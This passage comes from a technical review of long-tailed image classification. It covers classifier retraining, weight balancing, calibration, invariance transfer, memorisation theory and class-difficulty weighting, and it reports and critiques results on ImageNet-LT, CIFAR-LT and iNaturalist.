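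Better sampling raised the accuracy of joint training from 44.4% to 47.2% at most. Training the features with natural sampling and then fitting a new classifier did better, and even the nearest-class-mean classifier matched the best joint result. Network size mattered less than the classifier. Under joint training, a 152-layer ResNeXt was 3.4 points more accurate than the 50-layer one, while learnable scaling improved the 50-layer network by 5.5 points.

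Kang and colleagues also tested whether the features should keep changing in the second stage. Retraining the whole network gave 46.3% accuracy, and using a tenth of the learning rate raised this to 48.8%. Retraining only the last block of layers and the classifier gave 48.9%, still below the 49.5% from retraining the classifier alone. More complex classifiers did not help either. Adding a second layer to the classifier lowered accuracy from 49.4% to 48.0% on ImageNet-LT and from 68.2% to 61.2% on iNaturalist 2018.

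The next table shows the other two benchmarks. The iNaturalist column is for a ResNet-50 after 200 epochs.

| Method | Places-LT, Many | Places-LT, Medium | Places-LT, Few | Places-LT, All | iNaturalist 2018, All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, natural sampling | 45.7 | 27.3 | 8.2 | 30.2 | 65.8 |
| Nearest class mean | 40.4 | 37.1 | 27.3 | 36.4 | 63.1 |
| Classifier retraining | 42.0 | 37.6 | 24.9 | 36.7 | 68.2 |
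| τ-normalisation | 37.8 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 37.9 | 69.3 |
| Learnable weight scaling | 40.6 | 39.1 | 28.6 | 37.6 | 69.5 |

On Places-LT, τ-normalisation raised accuracy on Few classes by 23.6 points and lowered it on Many classes by 7.9. On iNaturalist it brought the three groups almost level, at 71.1%, 68.9% and 69.3%.

### Whether imbalance harms the features

Kang and colleagues found that natural sampling gave the best features overall, whichever classifier they fitted afterwards. They suggested that data imbalance "might not be an issue" for learning good features. Later work has repeated this with less caution. The 2023 survey *Revisiting Long-tailed Image Classification* states as a finding that imbalance does not impair the features.

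The experiment ranks four ways of sampling the same long-tailed images, but it does not show whether balanced data would have produced better features. Testing that would require training a second network on a balanced set of the same total size and fitting the same kind of classifier to both networks' features. The Places-LT results are even less informative, because that network started from features learned on the full, balanced ImageNet.

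Retraining the classifier on ImageNet-LT also left a large accuracy gap, with 61.5% on Many classes and 27.0% on Few. Poor features could explain the gap, but so could the difficulty of placing a class boundary with fewer than 20 images, even in a good feature space.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2019) independently found the same ranking in *BBN*. They trained features with ordinary cross-entropy, reweighting or resampling, then froze them and trained new classifiers in each of the three ways. Ordinary training gave the best features every time. In one test on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 50, the error was 58.6% with features from ordinary training, 63.2% with those from reweighting and 63.7% with those from resampling. The order stayed the same when they moved the features from CIFAR-100-LT to CIFAR-10-LT, or from iNaturalist 2017 to iNaturalist 2018. This strengthens the case against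 rebalancing during feature learning, but again there was no comparison with features from balanced data.

*Learning From Long-Tailed Data With Noisy Labels* (2021) used SimSiam, a self-supervised method that learns features without class labels, on versions of CIFAR-10 with imbalance factors of 1 (balanced), 50 and 100. In two-dimensional plots of the test features, the small classes stayed almost as well separated as with balanced data. Such plots are weak evidence because they distort distances and don't measure accuracy. Supervised training may also behave differently, since class sizes then affect the loss directly.

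Zhang, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?*, argue that long-tailed training leaves rare classes with poor features. They trained a network with two-dimensional features on CIFAR-10-LT. The training images of trucks, a rare class, formed a tight cluster, but the test images scattered. They call this underfitting because, they say, the cluster merely fills space left over by the head classes. However, overfitting would also produce tight training features and scattered test features. Without a comparison with balanced training data, the plot also cannot show whether the scatter comes from class imbalance or simply from having few truck images.

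Natural sampling alone does not give the best features that long-tailed images allow. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (2025) compared two contrastive methods, which learn by comparing images with one another, and found that its own method separated medium and tail classes more clearly than the earlier SBCL. Changes to ordinary supervised training can also improve the features, as the experiments below with weight decay and image mixing show.

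### Moving from features to classifier in one run

Zhou and colleagues built their result into a single network, the Bilateral-Branch Network (BBN). Its two branches share all layers except the last block and the classifier. One branch receives naturally sampled images. The other receives images from a reversed sampler, which draws each class with probability proportional to $1/n_y$, so the rarest class appears most often. The network adds the two sets of logits:

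$$z = \alpha W_c^\top f_c + (1-\alpha) W_r^\top f_r, \qquad \alpha = 1-\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2$$

Here $f_c$ and $W_c$ are the features and classifier of the natural branch, and $f_r$ and $W_r$ are those of the reversed branch. The same $\alpha$ weights the two losses, so training begins almost entirely on the natural branch and ends on the reversed one, though both keep learning throughout. At test time $\alpha$ is 0.5.

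The order of the shift affects the error. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance factor of 50, the error was 17.8% with this schedule, 21.6% with equal weights throughout and 22.7% when the reversed branch came first. Averaging two separately trained networks, one for each sampler, gave an error of 19.4%, so having two classifiers does not explain the whole gain.

On iNaturalist 2018, BBN had an error of 33.7%, compared with 36.3% for cross-entropy with deferred reweighting. Its margin over stronger methods was sometimes small. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, BBN had an error of 57.4%, compared with 58.0% for LDAM with deferred reweighting.

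### Regularising both stages

τ-normalisation corrects the lengths of the weight vectors after training. Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, controlled them during training instead, mainly with ordinary weight decay. They first tuned its strength for the whole network, using plain cross-entropy. They then retrained the classifier with the class-balanced loss, weight decay and a limit called MaxNorm, which shortens any weight vector longer than a radius $\delta$ after each step:

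$$w_y \leftarrow \min\left(1, \frac{\delta}{\lVert w_y\rVert}\right) w_y$$

The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100.

| Weight decay in first stage | Change to the classifier | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 64.1 | 35.8 | 11.4 | 38.4 |
| None | τ-normalisation | 59.5 | 38.2 | 25.9 | 42.0 |
| Tuned | None | 76.9 | 44.3 | 12.2 | 46.1 |
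| Tuned | τ-normalisation | 73.1 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 51.3 |
| Tuned | Class-balanced loss | 77.0 | 45.9 | 13.6 | 47.1 |
| Tuned | Class-balanced loss, weight decay | 72.8 | 49.7 | 31.8 | 52.4 |
| Tuned | Class-balanced loss, weight decay, MaxNorm | 72.6 | 51.9 | 32.6 | 53.4 |

Tuning weight decay in the first stage gained 7.7 points, nearly all on the Many and Medium classes. The Few classes benefited only after a change to the classifier. When both models used τ-normalisation, the one with tuned weight decay still had a 9.3-point advantage, which must come from better features, better weight directions or both.

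The class-balanced loss alone barely helped in the second stage, but adding weight decay to it raised accuracy on Few classes from 13.6% to 31.8%. This fits the earlier finding that the effect of loss weights fades when a classifier can separate its training images, unless a penalty limits the length of the weight vectors.

These CIFAR figures are somewhat inflated because Alshammari and colleagues tuned and tested on the same images, a common practice for this dataset. On ImageNet-LT, which has a separate validation set, their full method reached 53.9%. Tuned weight decay alone gave 48.6%, compared with 38.0% for their untuned baseline and 44.4% for Kang and colleagues' baseline, so the size of the gain depends heavily on which baseline is used.

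On iNaturalist 2018, forcing all weight vectors to equal length after training cut accuracy on many-shot classes from 74.5% to 11.2% and overall accuracy from 65.4% to 51.3%. τ-normalisation raised the same network's overall accuracy to 69.6%.

To avoid tuning the strength of a penalty, Zhang and colleagues developed a method that fixes the order of the lengths instead. It learns a scale for each class during classifier retraining, under the constraint that a rarer class can't have a smaller scale than a more common one. An old algorithm called pool adjacent violators enforces this by averaging neighbouring scales that are out of order. Going from the most common class to the rarest, scales of 1.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.5 would become 1.0, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.5. The method applies the same rule to a term in the biases.

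On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, this raised accuracy from 47.4% to 54.0%, only 0.6 points above the published result for weight balancing. The clearer advantage is that the method has no retraining weight decay to set. When Zhang and colleagues varied that setting between 0.0001 and 1, accuracy changed by 4.1 points. Adding their method to GLMC, a strong recent method, raised accuracy by 1.4 points on ImageNet-LT and 0.5 on iNaturalist 2018. Most of the ImageNet-LT gain came from Medium classes, while accuracy on Few classes rose only from 30.4% to 31.1%.

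### Fixing the classifier before training the features

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, reversed the usual order. Before training, they set the weight vectors to a randomly rotated version of the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse. They then kept the vectors' directions fixed and trained only the features. They proved that, in the Layer-Peeled Model, where features are free variables, the best features line up with these fixed vectors however uneven the class sizes are. Fixing the directions also prevents minority classes from merging.

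Cross-entropy both pulls an image's features towards the correct weight vector and pushes them away from the others. With the directions already fixed, Yang and colleagues kept only the pull. For vectors of length 1, their dot-regression loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(w_y^\top h - 1\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the feature vector. It reaches zero when the features point exactly along $w_y$.

Under severe imbalance, fixed directions helped only when combined with the new loss. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 200, fixed directions with cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 66.8% to 60.4%. In the main comparison at the same factor, fixed directions with the new loss raised accuracy from 67.3% to 71.9%. With DenseNet, another network design, the method slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT.

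On ImageNet-LT, the gain from fixed directions shrank from 7.2 points after 90 epochs (34.6% to 41.8%) to 0.4 points after 180 (44.3% to 44.7%). The early gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since Kang and colleagues reported 41.6% for joint training of a ResNet-50 in 90 epochs. Fixed directions seem to speed up training more than they improve final accuracy.

### Confidence after retraining

A retrained classifier may choose the right class more often and still report misleading probabilities. Zhong, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration for Long-Tailed Recognition*, measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into $B$ bins by confidence and averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence:

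$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|S_b|}{N_{\text{test}}}\left|\text{acc}(S_b)-\text{conf}(S_b)\right|$$

where $S_b$ is the set of predictions in bin $b$ and $N_{\text{test}}$ is the number of test images. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, a network with learnable weight scaling had 41.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 36.3%. It was heavily overconfident.

MiSLAS makes three changes to two-stage training. The first stage uses mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Before fitting the classifier, MiSLAS re-estimates the means and variances in the batch-normalisation layers, because class-balanced sampling changes the mix of images those layers receive. The second stage replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with $1-\varepsilon_y$, where $\varepsilon_y$ is larger for head classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, the target was 0.6 for the largest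 class and 0.9 for the smallest. Together, the changes raised accuracy to 47.0% and cut calibration error to 4.8%.

Mixup is another case where the features can improve without raising accuracy after joint training. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, ordinary training reached 45.7% accuracy without mixup and 45.5% with it. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy to 50.3% for the network trained without mixup and 51.7% for the one trained with it. Using mixup in the second stage did not raise accuracy further.

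Retraining the classifier can improve calibration. On ImageNet-LT, it lowered the calibration error from 13.7% to 9.0%, even without mixup. On iNaturalist 2018, MiSLAS was underconfident and had a calibration error of 7.7%, compared with 1.8% for simple retraining after mixup.

### Retraining after Balanced Softmax

Kang and colleagues started from networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which had biased them towards head classes. Terven and colleagues started from networks trained with Balanced Softmax and retrained only the classifier. They began with the classifier's existing weights and usually used batches of 16 classes with eight images each. In each comparison below, both versions share the same features, and the scores are averages over three runs.

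| Dataset | Classifier | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (factor 100) | Balanced Softmax | 61.9 | 40.4 | 19.9 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100-LT (factor 100) | Retrained | 57.2 | 41.0 | 25.1 | 41.1 |
| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | Retrained | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
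| Places-LT | Retrained | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

On CIFAR-100-LT, retraining the classifier raised accuracy on Few classes and lowered it on Many classes, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. On ImageNet-LT, the same tradeoff lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The second stage took 7 to 9% as long as the first on the two larger datasets.

Terven and colleagues' Few scores are not comparable with those of Kang and colleagues. In every row, the overall accuracy is almost exactly the plain average of the three group scores, which implies that each group holds about a third of the classes. Under the usual thresholds, Few classes make up only about 14% of ImageNet-LT, so Terven and colleagues' Few group for that dataset must include many classes with 20 or more images.

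Part of the shift towards rare classes may be overcorrection, which Ren and colleagues analysed when Balanced Softmax is combined with class-balanced sampling. The second stage here combines the two, because it samples classes evenly but keeps the original label prior in the loss. The Places-LT results are consistent with overcorrection, since accuracy was lower on Many classes than on Few. Terven and colleagues did not try ordinary cross-entropy in the second stage, which would have tested this explanation.

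They also tried to improve the boundaries of tail classes with artificial feature vectors. For each training image, they built a vector near the boundary between the correct class and its strongest competitor, and penalised the classifier unless the correct class scored higher there by a set margin. In the first version, the margin was meant for cosines but was applied to logits, which were 30 times as large. Training loss rose nearly a hundredfold, and accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT fell from about 40% to 24%.

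Correcting the units stopped the collapse, but the probes still lowered accuracy on Few classes from 25.1% to 20.7%. Terven and colleagues attribute the drop to the choice of competitor. The strongest competitor of a tail image is often a head class, so the probes lie close to head-class features and pull the tail weight vectors towards them. In their only run with randomly chosen competitors, accuracy on Few classes was 26.1%.

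## What few examples do to the features of rare classes

Retraining the classifier left a large gap between Many and Few classes on ImageNet-LT, and part of that gap may come from the features. With only five images of a class, a network has little chance to learn which differences between them are irrelevant, and it can fit all five without learning anything that helps it classify a new image of that class.

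### Whether invariance carries over between classes

Many differences between images are irrelevant in every class. A change of lighting does not turn a dog into a cat or a lorry into a bus. A network could therefore learn from its varied head-class images to ignore lighting in general, and the tail classes would benefit even if their own images all had the same lighting. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether this happens. (They are a different team from the one behind BBN.)

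The experiment required data in which the irrelevant change was known exactly. It used Kuzushiji-49, a set of small images of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, with each image altered once at random. One version had characters rotated by any angle, another had backgrounds in a random shade of grey, and a third had thickened or thinned strokes. Images were then removed until the largest class had 4,828 images and the smallest had 5, with 7,864 in total. Some characters may be easier to recognise than others, so the experiment was repeated with 30 random orderings of the classes from largest to smallest.

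Each image kept the same single alteration throughout training. In the rotated version, a class with five images therefore has only five angles, on average 72 degrees apart. In the largest class, the angles are on average less than a tenth of a degree apart.

To measure invariance, Zhou and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities for a test image $x$ with those for a newly altered copy $x'$. For the images of one class, the expected divergence is

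$$\text{eKLD} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j(x)\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x')}\right]$$

The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the alteration leaves the prediction unchanged, and 0.37 if the alteration moves a two-class prediction from 90% and 10% to 50% each. The measure ignores whether the prediction is correct, so a network that gave every image of a rare class the same wrong answer would score zero.

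In all three versions, the divergence rose as the classes got smaller. Deferred resampling, which switches to class-balanced sampling late in training, generally lowered the divergence but left a clear gap between large and small classes. When a class has only five rotated characters, resampling repeats them without adding new angles. A simpler convolutional network showed the same pattern as the 20-layer residual network.

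Small classes in these datasets had fewer original characters as well as fewer alterations, and either could have caused the trend. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a second group of datasets in which every class started from exactly five originals and larger classes had more alterations of those five. The network was still less invariant on smaller classes, so the number of originals cannot explain the trend. They concluded that the trend comes largely from the variety of alterations the network was trained on.

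This control does not separate the effects of variety and frequency, because the larger classes still supplied more training images. Frequency is a less likely explanation in light of the main experiment, where the trend persisted after resampling. But only the last 20 of the 50 epochs used balanced sampling, so frequency may still have affected the features learned before then.

### Learning the alterations from the data

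If invariance does not carry over to rare classes by itself, a second network might transfer it. Zhou and colleagues proposed Generative Invariance Transfer (GIT), which first trains a generator to produce altered versions of an image. They used MUNIT as the generator, a network for translating between two collections of pictures, such as outline drawings and photographs of handbags, and gave it the same long-tailed dataset as both collections. The generator does not receive the class label, which encourages it to learn changes that apply to any class.

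The classifier then trains on batches in which the generator has altered up to half the images without changing their labels. The generator alters only images from classes with fewer than 25 images in the traffic-sign data, 100 in CIFAR-100-LT and 500 in CIFAR-10-LT.

On the Kuzushiji sets, the generator made invariance more even across classes. Combined with cross-entropy and deferred resampling, it raised accuracy from 42.2% to 50.0% on the version with varied backgrounds and from 39.5% to 49.2% on the version with varied strokes. Zhou and colleagues also trained with unlimited samples of the true alteration, which gave 44.2% on backgrounds and 53.6% on strokes. They suggest that the generator did better than the true alteration on backgrounds because it had also learned natural variation in the characters, in which case invariance to the background explains only part of the gain. They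 did not try the generator on rotation because they knew of no similar network that had learned to rotate images.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on a balanced test set. All methods use deferred resampling. RandAugment applies standard image changes chosen at random from a fixed list and learns nothing from the head classes.

| Dataset and loss | No addition | With generator | With RandAugment |
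|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, cross-entropy | 64.5 | 75.2 | – |
| Traffic signs, LDAM | 77.3 | 81.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10-LT, cross-entropy | 74.3 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-10-LT, LDAM | 76.7 | 78.8 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, cross-entropy | 41.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, LDAM | 43.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 |
| iNaturalist 2018, cross-entropy | 57.6 | 55.0 | – |
| iNaturalist 2018, LDAM | 57.5 | 53.1 | – |

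The largest gains were on traffic signs, where weather, lighting and backgrounds vary in much the same way for every sign. The 10.7-point gain with cross-entropy is partly due to a weak starting point, since ordinary training without resampling had reached 68.9%.

On iNaturalist, the generator lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 4.5 points in single runs with three loss functions. Zhou and colleagues think a dataset with so many classes may need a more powerful generator to preserve the differences between them. Colour is irrelevant to classifying a car but can distinguish two species of bird, so a generator that changes colours freely could produce an image of the wrong species.

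The size limit was also necessary. Without it, accuracy fell on the largest CIFAR-10-LT classes, whose real images were already varied enough. With cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT, using the generator on all classes gave 39.8% accuracy, lower than using no generator.

RandAugment beat the generator in four of the six CIFAR comparisons, including both with focal loss. On CIFAR-100-LT, RandAugment with plain cross-entropy reached 45.5%, higher than any of the generator's results. Adding variety therefore helps there, but the variety does not have to come from the head classes.

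### Where the features of new images land

The Kuzushiji experiments measured changes in the predictions, while other researchers looked at the features. The training features of a class gather around one point (neural collapse), but the features of new images from a tail class tend to lie elsewhere. *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning* (2020) calls this feature deviation and attributes the overfitting of tail classes in convolutional networks to it.

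The simplest measure of it is the distance between the mean features of a class in training and in testing:

$$d_y = \left\lVert \bar{\Phi}_y^{\text{train}} - \bar{\Phi}_y^{\text{test}} \right\rVert$$

*Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023) found that this distance grows as the number of training images falls. Test features of tail classes drifted towards similar head classes, often several at once. The distance would grow somewhat even if training and test features had the same distribution, because a mean over five images is a noisy estimate. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of training images from each class. The distance also measures only how far the centre has moved, whereas Hwang and colleagues measured how widely the features spread.

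The remedy proposed in 2020 compensates for the deviation without removing it. During training, the loss divides each logit by a class-dependent temperature, which is larger for rarer classes, so the network must produce larger tail logits to fit its training images. Testing uses the logits without this division. Suppose a tail class has a temperature of 2 and a training image needs a score of 3 after division to be classified correctly. The network has to raise the logit to 6. If deviation lowers the logit of a new image to 4, the image is still assigned to the tail class when the highest competing logit is 3.

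This loss is the vector-scaling loss with only its multiplicative factors, which raised accuracy in the comparison reported earlier. But Kini and colleagues derived the same factors from the margins of a linear classifier, without assuming any feature deviation, so the gain is weak evidence that feature deviation causes the problem.

Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021), in *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, examined whether the deviation comes from the order in which a network fits its classes. They trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10-LT and compared the class with 5,000 images to the one with 50. For most of training, the network assigned most of the small class's training images to larger classes, and it fitted them only near convergence.

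With two classes, let $p$ be the predicted probability of the head class and $w$ the weight vector that favours it. The gradient of the loss with respect to an image's features is $(p-1)w$ for a head image and $p\,w$ for a tail image. If the network gives both images $p=0.95$, the gradient is 19 times as large for the tail image as for the head image. Ye and colleagues argue that these large gradients make the network push the tail features further than necessary, using details that separate the few training images but do not recur in new ones.

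Their method slows down the fitting of head classes. At an intermediate layer, it blends the features of a head-class image with those of another image from the batch and keeps the head-class label. The other image contributes at most half of the blend, and tail-class features stay almost unchanged. With this method, training accuracy rose at more similar rates in head and tail classes, and the gradients became more even. In a test with two classes of 5,000 images and two of 50, two-dimensional feature plots showed less deviation between training and test images. Blending features may also regularise the network in other ways, so this result does not establish that the large gradients had caused the deviation.

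### The argument that rare images must be memorised

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that fitting a few tail images closely, which these accounts treat as a fault, can be necessary for the best possible accuracy. In his model, each class is a mixture of subtypes, such as birds in close-up, in foliage and against the sky. A few subtypes are common and many are rare. His central assumption is that a learner cannot classify a subtype reliably until it has seen an example of it.

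A training set of 1,000 images might be drawn from data in which common subtypes make up 89%, 100 rare subtypes make up 0.1% each, and 1,000 outlier subtypes make up 0.001% each. On average, about 37 of the rare subtypes and 10 of the outliers appear exactly once in training. If the learner would otherwise get all these subtypes wrong, memorising the 37 rare labels raises its accuracy on new images by 3.7 percentage points, while memorising the 10 outlier labels adds only 0.01 points. But with a single image of each subtype, the learner cannot distinguish the rare subtypes from the outliers, so it has to memorise both to get the 3.7-point gain.

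Feldman's theorem puts a price on each such image that the learner fails to fit. The expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ times the expected number of misclassified training images that appeared once, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subtype. The ratio is the average frequency of a subtype, given that it has appeared once, and is about 0.08% in the example.

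Feldman also worked out a case with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 images, in which the frequency of the $i$th most common subtype is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the images are the only example of their subtype, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses the labels of these images gets 90% of them wrong, so its error is about $0.17\times0.9\times0.47$, or 7 percentage points, above the optimum of about 15%.

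When some labels are wrong, memorising the only image of a subtype still helps if its given label is more likely than any other to be correct. But if a mislabelled image belongs to a subtype with many images, the model can learn the right label from the other images, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

An earlier experiment, by Arpit and colleagues in 2017, seemed to contradict the theory. Regularisation made their networks worse at fitting random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Feldman replied that nearly all these networks still fitted the real training labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy was at most 78%. The networks had therefore memorised many real labels despite the regularisation.

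*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, proposing that memorised rare examples can help a model handle rare features in new combinations. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theorems apply to more typical datasets. Real subtypes may share features, which would weaken the central assumption.

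### Measuring memorisation in trained networks

Feldman defined memorisation by what happens when an image is removed. The memorisation score of training image $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } x_i \mid \text{trained with } x_i) - P(\text{correct on } x_i \mid \text{trained without } x_i)$$

The probabilities are over random differences between training runs. The influence of $x_i$ on a test image is given by the same formula, with both terms evaluated on the test image while $x_i$ is still the example added to or removed from the training set.

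In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. For every image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. This avoided retraining without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of runs.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The high-scoring images were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled examples, as the theory predicts.

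A more specific prediction is that single memorised training images should determine whether particular test images are classified correctly. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
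| Pairs found | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 8.9% | 2.9% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 774 | 1,298 |

Retraining the CIFAR-100 network without the training images in these pairs reduced overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. Most of these training images therefore helped with a few similar test images and had little effect on the rest.

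Near-duplicates inflate the result to some extent. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series, though more than 80% of the influences were lower. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler found that 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set. Memorising a photograph helps a classifier label its duplicate in a benchmark, but such duplicates will seldom appear in practical use.

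Both datasets have classes of nearly equal size, so the experiments cover rare appearances within classes rather than rare classes. In a class with only five training images, each image may be the only example of its subtype. A balanced test set then gives that subtype much more weight than it has in the training data, so memorising that image should improve test accuracy more than in Feldman's calculation.

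*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that useful rare images and mislabelled ones can have equally high memorisation scores, so a high score does not show that an image is useful. One can tell them apart only by their influence on test images.

Feldman and Zhang also tested whether memorisation takes place in the final classifier. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features and fitted thousands of new linear classifiers on random 70% subsets. Only 38 images had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The frozen features already placed atypical images near the rest of their class, so the classifier no longer had to memorise them. This suggests a limit to the two-stage methods of the previous section, because the second stage fits its boundaries to training features that the first stage has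 made easier to classify than those of new tail images.

### Suppressing memorisation in a vision transformer

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used a measure that takes less compute because it needs only one training run. They gave every training image a second label, drawn at random from 100,000 possibilities for ImageNet. An extra linear layer learned to predict this label from the features without affecting them. Since the labels are random, the layer can predict them only if the features identify individual images.

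Becker and colleagues applied this to ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. After ordinary training on ImageNet, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. They then added a penalty that changed the features to make these predictions fail, and test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. When they shuffled the random labels every epoch, so that the penalty could no longer target memorisation, accuracy did not improve.

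The penalty's benefit depended on the amount of data. On small fractions of ImageNet the penalty did not help, although the networks memorised more. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. On ImageNet-LT, the penalised network could no longer recognise classes with few training images. Becker and colleagues conclude that memorisation helps when data are sparse, which is consistent with Feldman's argument.

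The ImageNet-LT result has another possible explanation. If the features identify only an image's class, and that class has five images, the extra layer can still guess the image's random label correctly one time in five. For a class of 1,280 images, it would be right only one time in 1,280. The penalty therefore discourages the network from recognising small classes, whether or not it memorises single images.

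The measure can also miss memorisation. When the penalty acted on the last of the transformer's 12 layers, random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Memorisation had partly moved to earlier layers, so the improvement on full ImageNet does not show that removing memorisation from the whole network helps. A penalty on all 12 layers suppressed memorisation throughout but did not improve test accuracy.

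### Which explanations compete

Missing variety may cause feature deviation. For example, if a network has not learned to ignore rotation for a rare character, a new image at an unfamiliar angle will have different features from the training images.

Ye and colleagues offer a partly rival explanation, that competition with larger classes causes the deviation. If so, the deviation should shrink when all classes have five images, because the network would not fit some of them long before others, but it should remain if missing variety is the cause. Fang and colleagues compared balanced and imbalanced training sets and showed that scarcity does not fully explain low accuracy on small classes, but they did not measure feature deviation. Both causes could operate together.

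Feldman's argument is compatible with the finding that networks overfit tail classes. Memorising an image can help a network classify the few test images that resemble it, even if the features of all other images of the class are still misplaced. The two views have different implications for regularisation. If rare images must be memorised, limiting memorisation should hurt tail classes most.

The evidence on this point is mixed. Becker and colleagues' penalty hurt the tail classes of ImageNet-LT, and they also found that weight decay makes random labels harder to predict on CIFAR-100. But Alshammari and colleagues found that tuning weight decay improved accuracy on tail classes once they had also corrected the classifier. They did not measure memorisation, so their networks may still have memorised the labels that mattered.

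## Uneven variation within a class

A class whose images vary widely in appearance needs more training images than a uniform one. How hard a class is to learn therefore depends on how much its images vary as well as how many there are.

### How many images a varied class needs

Suppose a classifier represents each class by the mean of its training features, as the nearest-class-mean classifier does. Let $\mu_y$ be the true mean over all possible images of class $y$, and let $\sigma_y^2$ be the average squared distance of an image's features from that mean. If the $n_y$ training images are independent draws, their individual errors partly cancel, and the expected squared error of the estimated mean is

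$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \bar{\Phi}_y^{\text{train}} - \mu_y \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma_y^2}{n_y}$$

A class with twice the spread $\sigma_y$ therefore needs four times as many images for an equally accurate estimate of its mean. With a spread of 1 and 25 images, the expected squared error is 0.04. With a spread of 2, the error is 0.16 for 25 images and 0.04 for 100. By this formula, the mean of the largest class in ImageNet-LT (1,280 images) would be as uncertain as that of the smallest (5 images) if the largest class had 16 times the spread.

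Real photographs are often not independent. Ten pictures of one bird on one branch contain little more information than a single picture. The formula also covers only the position of the mean. A widely spread class may overlap with its neighbours in feature space, and more images do not remove overlap caused by the features.

### Measures of class difficulty

In *Class-Difficulty Based Methods for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, Sinha, Ohashi and Nakamura (2022) trained a 10-layer network on ImageNet-LT in the ordinary way, and its per-class accuracy followed image count only loosely. One class with 1,246 training images reached 45% accuracy, while another with 150 reached 95%. With 50 test images per class, this 50-point gap is far too large to be chance. Both classes belong to the Many group, so the usual group averages would hide the gap.

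*Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) also reports that, in the same dataset, black swans had high accuracy despite few training images, while the Appenzeller, a Swiss mountain dog, had poor accuracy despite enough images. ImageNet contains several other Swiss mountain dogs with similar markings, so the Appenzeller's poor accuracy is probably due to resemblance between classes rather than variation within one.

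Sinha and colleagues measure difficulty directly. After each epoch they test the network on a separate balanced set of images, and they weight the loss of class $c$ by

$$w_c = (1 - A_c)^\tau$$

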